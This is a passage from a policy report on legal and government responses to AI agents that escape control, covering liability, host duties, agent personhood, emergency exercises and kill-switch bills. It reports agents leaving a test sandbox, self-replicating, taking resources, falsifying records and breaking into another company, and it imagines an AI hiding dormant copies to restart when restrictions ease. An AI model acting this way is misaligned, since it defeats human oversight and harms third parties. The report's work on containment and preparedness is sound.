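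AULA can make the owner liable for unregistered copies, but only by contract, which does not help a stranger whose server a copy enters. Legislators could instead make operators strictly liable to anyone harmed by an unregistered copy that their agent created. That would give operators a strong reason to block copying. The victim would still need to prove which agent made the copy, and an unregistered copy has no registry entry linking it to its parent. The statute should therefore require operators to log every copying attempt, and should reduce the liability of those who promptly report an escaped copy.

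### Duties on cloud providers and hosts

Many hosts ask new customers for little more than an email address and a payment card. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities, much as banks do. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule. Such checks would make a John Doe lawsuit far more useful, because the host could supply a verified name. But they would not catch an agent that used a stolen identity or persuaded a person to open the account, and some operators would move to countries without the rule.

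A duty on hosting companies to suspend an agent once notified can work even if nobody identifies the agent's owner. The EU's Digital Services Act comes close to creating such a duty, because a hosting company can lose its protection from liability for what customers store if it knows of illegal activity and does not act quickly. The United States has a similar system for copyright but not for hacking. A US hacking victim could argue that a host was negligent to ignore a warning. The host might rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for content that others provide, but it is unclear whether an agent's break-in counts as content.

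The host should freeze the server and keep a copy of its data, because deleting the agent could destroy the best evidence of who set it up. The victim's notice should identify the server and include logs of the attack, and the customer should have a quick way to object. A few hours would be a reasonable deadline for a live intrusion.

Notices are less useful against hijacked household devices. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, one would become about 1,000 in a month, each with a different owner. No victim could contact all the owners, so governments would have to stop the spread.

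### The costs of these rules

Identity checks would affect people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents. Hosts would also accumulate identity documents that criminals want to steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity photos from about 70,000 users. AULA protects privacy better, since its public register contains no names. But the registrar knows who is behind every entry, so it would be an attractive target. Local law would determine when it had to reveal a name.

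Developers who publish a model's weights cannot register the copies that strangers run. Making them answer for all those copies would stop most small developers from publishing. That would be a loss, since Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model to investigate the July attack. Whoever runs an agent should have to register it, but only if it can spend money, make contracts or act on other people's computers. A hobbyist testing ten copies at home would not need to register them.

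Fixed costs are harder for small hosts to bear. Suppose it costs $300,000 a year to have staff ready to answer urgent notices at any hour. That is 30 cents per customer for a host with a million customers, but $150 for one with 2,000, which may be more than a cheap server costs for a year. Exempting small hosts would attract ownerless agents to them, so letting these hosts share an emergency desk would be better. If lawmakers limited identity checks to customers who rent powerful chips, the checks would soon miss many of the agents that matter, assuming Zhou and Freeman are right about small models.

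A company could also send false notices to knock a competitor offline. American copyright law makes people who knowingly send false notices liable for the harm, and a rule for AI agents should do the same. With that protection, suspension on notice is the most attractive of these measures, because it mainly affects customers whose servers are attacking someone, while identity checks affect everyone.

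### Making the agent itself a legal person

A more radical idea is to let victims sue the agent. Companies are already legal persons, so they can own property and a court can order them to pay damages. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea the following year, and by 2020 the Parliament had turned against it. Burgess suggests that the law could hold agents responsible when it becomes impractical to trace responsibility to a human. He imagines the law treating an agent first as an artefact, then as a minor, and only later as a responsible individual.

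Personhood would give the victim a party to sue, but the victim could collect damages only if that party had assets that could be found. In 2022 an American regulator sued the Ooki DAO, an online trading organisation with no registered company behind it. The judge let the regulator deliver court papers through a chat box on the organisation's website. Nobody defended the case, and in 2023 the judge ruled that the organisation counted as a person under the relevant statute and ordered it to pay $643,542.

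If an ownerless agent holds cryptocurrency, a court could seize the funds without treating the agent as a legal person. Maritime law lets a creditor sue a ship, which the court can sell if no owner comes forward. American prosecutors already bring similar cases against cryptocurrency. Lawmakers could give an agent's victims the right to sue its cryptocurrency in the same way.

The best argument against personhood is that it could protect the humans responsible. An operator could give an agent a few hundred dollars, let it cause millions in damage and leave the victims with only the agent to sue. Compulsory insurance or a requirement that agents hold minimum funds would prevent this, but somebody would have to pay in advance, and an anonymous operator would not. Werbach's bond could provide the same money while leaving the operator liable. Blycha and colleagues attach every obligation to an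 existing person or company, though they say their scheme could include agents if the law ever recognised them as persons.

A compensation fund would help victims who will never identify the operator more than a new kind of defendant would. British motor insurers jointly finance a bureau that compensates people injured by untraced drivers. AI developers and large cloud providers could pay into a similar fund to cover clean-up costs for companies whose systems ownerless agents enter. A flat rate would do little to deter carelessness, so a company's contribution should rise with the number of ownerless agents found using its models or servers.

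## Government plans for an AI system nobody controls

If an escaped agent has spread across several countries or thousands of household devices, no victim, host or developer can stop it alone. Governments could order hosts, network operators and power companies to act together, but none appears to have published a full plan for doing so. Think tanks have done most of the detailed work.

### RAND's study of emergency preparedness

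Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for the US government to prepare for urgent national security threats from AI, including loss of control. In a 2025 report for RAND, Somani and colleagues concentrated on loss of control, which they define as a situation in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Because the definition requires only that catastrophe be possible, a government using it could declare an emergency before anyone was hurt.

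The RAND team applied emergency planning methods to three stages: detection, escalation and containment. For detection, authorities rely heavily on AI developers, who test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. Independent evaluators check little of this work, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Open-weight models are even harder to monitor, since people can modify and run them with hardly any oversight. Governments and developers also disagree about which abilities are dangerous and which warning signs to look for.

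Companies' published safety frameworks are inconsistent about how to raise the alarm at the escalation stage. The team considers firewalls and malware detection essential for containment but possibly insufficient.

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments agree with developers on a definition and detection criteria, track computing resources, consider mandatory incident reporting and protect whistleblowers. They also recommend that developers write clear escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. American states have since adopted versions of the reporting and whistleblower proposals, but have done much less about escalation and containment, which require someone to act on the information.

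### A practice crisis for US officials

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that explored how such an emergency might look from the White House. Over two months starting in spring 2025, RAND ran the same two-hour scenario four times, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The participants played members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior group that advises the president in a crisis.

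In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators confirm that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

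The participants' first decision depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI system, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so acting on a wrong guess could make the best response impossible.

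Participants also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them to act more aggressively. This is worrying because they would be most uncertain in the first few days, when they would also know least about the attacker. Some steps made sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

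In the second half, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue agents but did not know how. They also wanted to shut down infected machines without shutting down everything, but to do that they would have needed to know which machines were in use, which were vulnerable and how to reach the manufacturers, many of them abroad. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks, so officials would need separate, secure communications to organise any response.

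The participants also asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, and a private channel to China. They thought the analysts might have to come from AI companies, which employ most of the experts. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that this would also destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

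The exercise is better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what would work. RAND chose a scenario in which the agents had already spread everywhere, and two-thirds of the participants were analysts. But the July 2026 intrusion supports the finding on attribution, because for nine days nobody knew whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. That delay would have been far more dangerous if the agents had damaged a power station and officials had suspected China.

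After a serious attack by AI agents, the government could ask every frontier developer to search its logs within hours and report back. This partial remedy would take little effort. It would miss open-weight models and uncooperative foreign developers, but it could have identified OpenAI's agents several days sooner.

### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI system that had spread worldwide and threatened the survival of humanity or the government. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would do less damage than global ones in cases where they were enough.

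The most precise option is to use other AI against the system. One type of program, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself across networks and compete with the rogue system for computing power. Another, a "hunter/killer", would find the system and delete it. Both are speculative, and either could get out of control itself, leaving a government with two uncontrolled systems. Gruetzemacher thinks a hunter/killer would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target.

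Another option is to shut down the internet so that the system could not spread further or coordinate its copies, but the internet has few central points of failure. To stop traffic between networks, the US government would need to control nearly all the largest network operators at once, and most of them are probably based abroad.

It might be easier to disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine are headquartered in the United States. But stored copies of the directory would keep most websites reachable for about a day, and a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

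Physical disconnection would be slower. Networks connect at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would still work. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet, while banks, emergency services and factories struggled to operate.

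The most destructive option is an electromagnetic pulse. The United States would detonate nuclear weapons in space, and the burst of energy could damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one detonation produces a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 detonations, with time between them for the atmosphere to recover.

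Nobody knows how much damage electromagnetic pulses from nuclear detonations would do to computers. A metal-sided building without windows reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres may have similar protection. The power grid is probably more vulnerable, but people need it as much as the AI system does. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

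Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. His analysis also gives governments a strong reason to care about the detection lag. While a rogue system is still in one data centre, officials can cut the power there, and they would need to consider these extreme measures only after it had spread.

### Matching the response to the incident

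In Gruetzemacher's framework for choosing a response, the first question is whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A response plan is useless if control cannot be regained, so he recommends removing the conditions that would allow such a loss. For example, autonomous machines could have hardware that requires cryptographic authorisation from a human, and power stations could have physical shutdown controls that no software can override.

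When regaining control is difficult but possible, the response depends on the cause. An accident, such as a runaway competition between AI systems, should stop once someone breaks the connection between them. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

In an adversarial case, the AI system deliberately resists control and adapts to each countermeasure. Officials would escalate in steps, each requiring more senior approval, and keep every measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. He divides both kinds of response into three classes by severity.

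| Class | Disruption to infrastructure | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor, at most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures |
| 1 | Significant restrictions | Emergency orders from regulators, division of national networks, controls on computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response |
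| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production despite catastrophic damage |

Gruetzemacher illustrates the danger of lifting containment too early with a scenario in which an AI system hides dormant parts of itself on household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when restrictions ease. He therefore wants responders to restart computers in a diagnostic "safe mode". He also recommends more resilient supplies of food, medicine and power, partly because officials will hesitate to order a shutdown they expect to kill people.

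Stix and colleagues, of Apollo Research, classify incidents by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). They placed 12 scenarios from earlier research on these two scales. A "deviation" does too little damage to count as a national-level event under the US government's risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, but people can still contain it, though this may take a great deal of money and effort. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction.

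Stix and colleagues' practical advice is mostly about what to do before an escape. They focus on three things people can already manage, because researchers don't yet know which abilities or tendencies in a model lead to loss of control. These are the system's deployment context (what it is for and where it runs), its affordances and its permissions. They recommend extra care in high-stakes settings such as critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. They argue that these limits would still be necessary if researchers solved the alignment problem, because even a model with the right goals could malfunction.

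Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent to order supplies. The agent has a payment account and passwords for suppliers' websites. After the group suspends it, copies appear on 40 rented servers in three countries and continue ordering. The flood of orders disables the website of a regional blood supplier.

Stix and colleagues would probably have treated the hospital as a high-stakes setting from the start and asked why a purchasing agent could rent servers. A payment account limited to approved suppliers might have prevented the escape. The incident would count as a deviation as long as the harm stayed regional and the hosts could easily stop the copies. If the copies spread to thousands of household devices and disrupted hospitals nationwide, it could become bounded loss of control.

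Under Gruetzemacher's framework, the early incident would not count as a loss of control because it would be too easy to reverse, but his Class 0 measures would still suit it. The hosts could freeze the 40 servers without disrupting anyone else. The hospital group would then change its passwords and search for dormant copies before reconnecting to its suppliers. If the copies reached household devices, the government might need Class 1 measures, such as restricting part of the network.

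The two approaches complement each other, since one limits what an agent can reach and the other deals with an agent that gets out anyway. But it may be hard to tell an accident from an adversary on the first day. An agent that deliberately evades suspension can look just like one that a faulty backup program keeps restarting. Gruetzemacher excludes detection and verification from his framework. Responders should therefore start with quick, reversible steps that suit both causes, such as freezing the servers. They would still need to know whom to call in each of the three countries.

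### China's four-phase system

China already has a general emergency system that it could extend to AI. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that the country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response and rescue, and rebuilding. In February 2025 the government's national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention.

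A national standards committee, TC260, applied the four phases to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. In principle, a Chinese company can look up how serious an incident is and what to do next. But China's existing rules mostly concern prohibited content and ordinary security, and Zhang and colleagues consider its preparations for catastrophes underdeveloped.

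One proposal is to make frontier safety policies compulsory. In these policies, a developer promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to add particular safeguards once a model reaches a set threshold. For example, a developer might have to protect a model's weights much more strongly if the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The thresholds and safeguards would belong to the prevention phase, and the regular tests to the monitoring phase.

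This would give regulators earlier warning but would do little once a developer had lost control. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, saying their focus is more like making buildings fire-resistant than adding fire escapes. For the response phase, they suggest that developers withdraw the model and computing providers cut off the hardware it needs to spread, but neither step would stop copies running on stolen or foreign machines.

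Companies also do not always keep or publish their safety policies. Three Chinese developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but none has. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A legal duty would make such promises harder to abandon. The duty should also cover tests of dangerous abilities, because OpenAI's agents escaped during one.

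Chinese authorities have already shown that they can act quickly to restrict the use of an AI agent. After OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread rapidly through China's technology companies and local governments in early 2026, they warned that it might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data, and they restricted its use in state companies and government agencies. An escaped agent would be much harder to deal with than OpenClaw, which was a known product that its users could switch off.

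### What governments still lack

There is no agreed trigger for an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale from 0 to 5, based on seven indicators such as deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Level 1 covers behaviour that researchers have seen only in controlled tests. Level 4 includes cases with three or more indicators at once, deliberate concealment or measurable harm.

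The July intrusion could fit either of those levels. It began in a test, but the agents took resources without permission, falsified some records and harmed another company. A government using this scale would have to specify that an incident stops counting as a controlled test once an agent reaches someone else's computers.

The same problem affects the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large AI company to restrict or shut down a system after certain incidents. These include interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

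However, the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The bill defines it as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when OpenAI's agents left their sandbox. OpenAI could reply that its hacking test was another form of structured testing, a term the bill does not define. Congress could resolve the ambiguity with a one-sentence amendment.

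It is also unclear which US agency would take charge. The bill would give the decision to Homeland Security, which would have to consult the Commerce Department and the head of national intelligence. Moran's separate bill would send incident reports to the Commerce Department, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department evaluate the risk of loss of control. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found that the federal government's AI Action Plan left questions about authority unanswered.

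President Trump's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, could answer these questions. The Washington Examiner reported its creation in October 2026, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its public deadlines so far concern companies' safety teams, auditors and internal controls, and it does not appear to have published an emergency plan. An intelligence chief is in a good position to find out who is behind an attack, but has no general power to order a company or network operator to shut anything down.

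The government used export controls to force a developer to withdraw its models in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), officials worried that someone had got round Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic thought the problem was minor.

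Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but uncertain, partly because using a model over the internet may not count as exporting it. He also criticises the lack of published standards or a defined process. The restriction was temporary (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

The episode shows that the government can get a model withdrawn quickly if the developer obeys and controls the servers the model runs on. But an order about foreign users would not necessarily stop American employees from running an internal test like OpenAI's. It could even exclude foreign researchers whose help the developer needed to fix the problem.

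The *AI Kill Switch Act* would provide a clearer power. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but the request would not suspend the order. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day. This is a reasonable balance between speed and fairness. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, but California officials have recommended a similar state power.

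None of these measures would reach copies that a developer no longer controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that a powerful AI system runs on many computers, so unplugging one would not stop it. The article also describes a 2024 CNAS proposal for advanced chips that stop working without a valid licence. This could stop some stolen copies, but countries would have to agree to use such chips, and a small model on household devices would not need them. A useful emergency law would therefore also cover hosts and network operators, with strict time limits and quick court review.

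International contacts are even less developed. All four groups in RAND's exercise wanted to cooperate with China but recognised that this would be hard to arrange during a crisis. Chatham House suggests using existing institutions while governments negotiate treaties. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and the UN's digital technology office could write procedures for cross-border incidents.

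A simpler first step would be for each government to name an office that answers urgent calls about AI at any hour and can contact local hosting providers. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. Governments could set up an AI hotline cheaply before a comparable crisis.

Few people have practised for any of this. Besides RAND's four sessions, the Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises, which revealed a gap in knowledge about the consequences of losing control. Such discussions expose missing plans but cannot test whether a shutdown order would work. Governments could test that by asking a developer to stop a harmless test agent and timing the response. They could call on a Saturday night, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on a Saturday.

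### Whether these plans are a distraction

Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that kill switches address the wrong problem. In her view, OpenAI presented its own security failure as proof that its models were extraordinarily powerful, which helped to advertise them. A shutdown power would not have corrected what she considers the real faults, which were that the company disabled safeguards, contained its test badly and had no outside oversight. She would prefer compulsory incident reports, independent audits, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to others.

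She also warns that a poor rule can be hard to remove once companies and regulators have built their procedures around it, as happened with website cookie notices. Stix and colleagues, who take loss of control very seriously, share part of this concern. They fear that vague definitions will lead to false alarms and make people sceptical of the real danger.

The evidence published since July supports much of Klonick's case. OpenAI missed several warnings, and ordinary precautions could have prevented the break-in. A government with a kill switch would not have used it from 8 to 13 July, because nobody had told it that anything was wrong.

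But she is less convincing when she says the models escaped because "someone left the door open". OpenAI's agents twice found flaws that nobody had known about, and other models have copied themselves between computers in tests. Good security makes an escape less likely but doesn't rule it out, so governments still need to plan for one.

Much emergency planning for an uncontrolled AI system, such as backup communications, better attribution and a way to isolate a compromised data centre, would also help against criminals and hostile states. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a country's strategy for competing in AI. On this view, a country that can recover from failures is better placed to keep using the technology.

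The objection is strongest against expensive preparations for the most extreme scenarios, such as building hunter/killer AI or planning nuclear detonations. Governments should first set up reporting duties, emergency contacts and drills, which cost little and would also help with incidents far less serious than a global loss of control.
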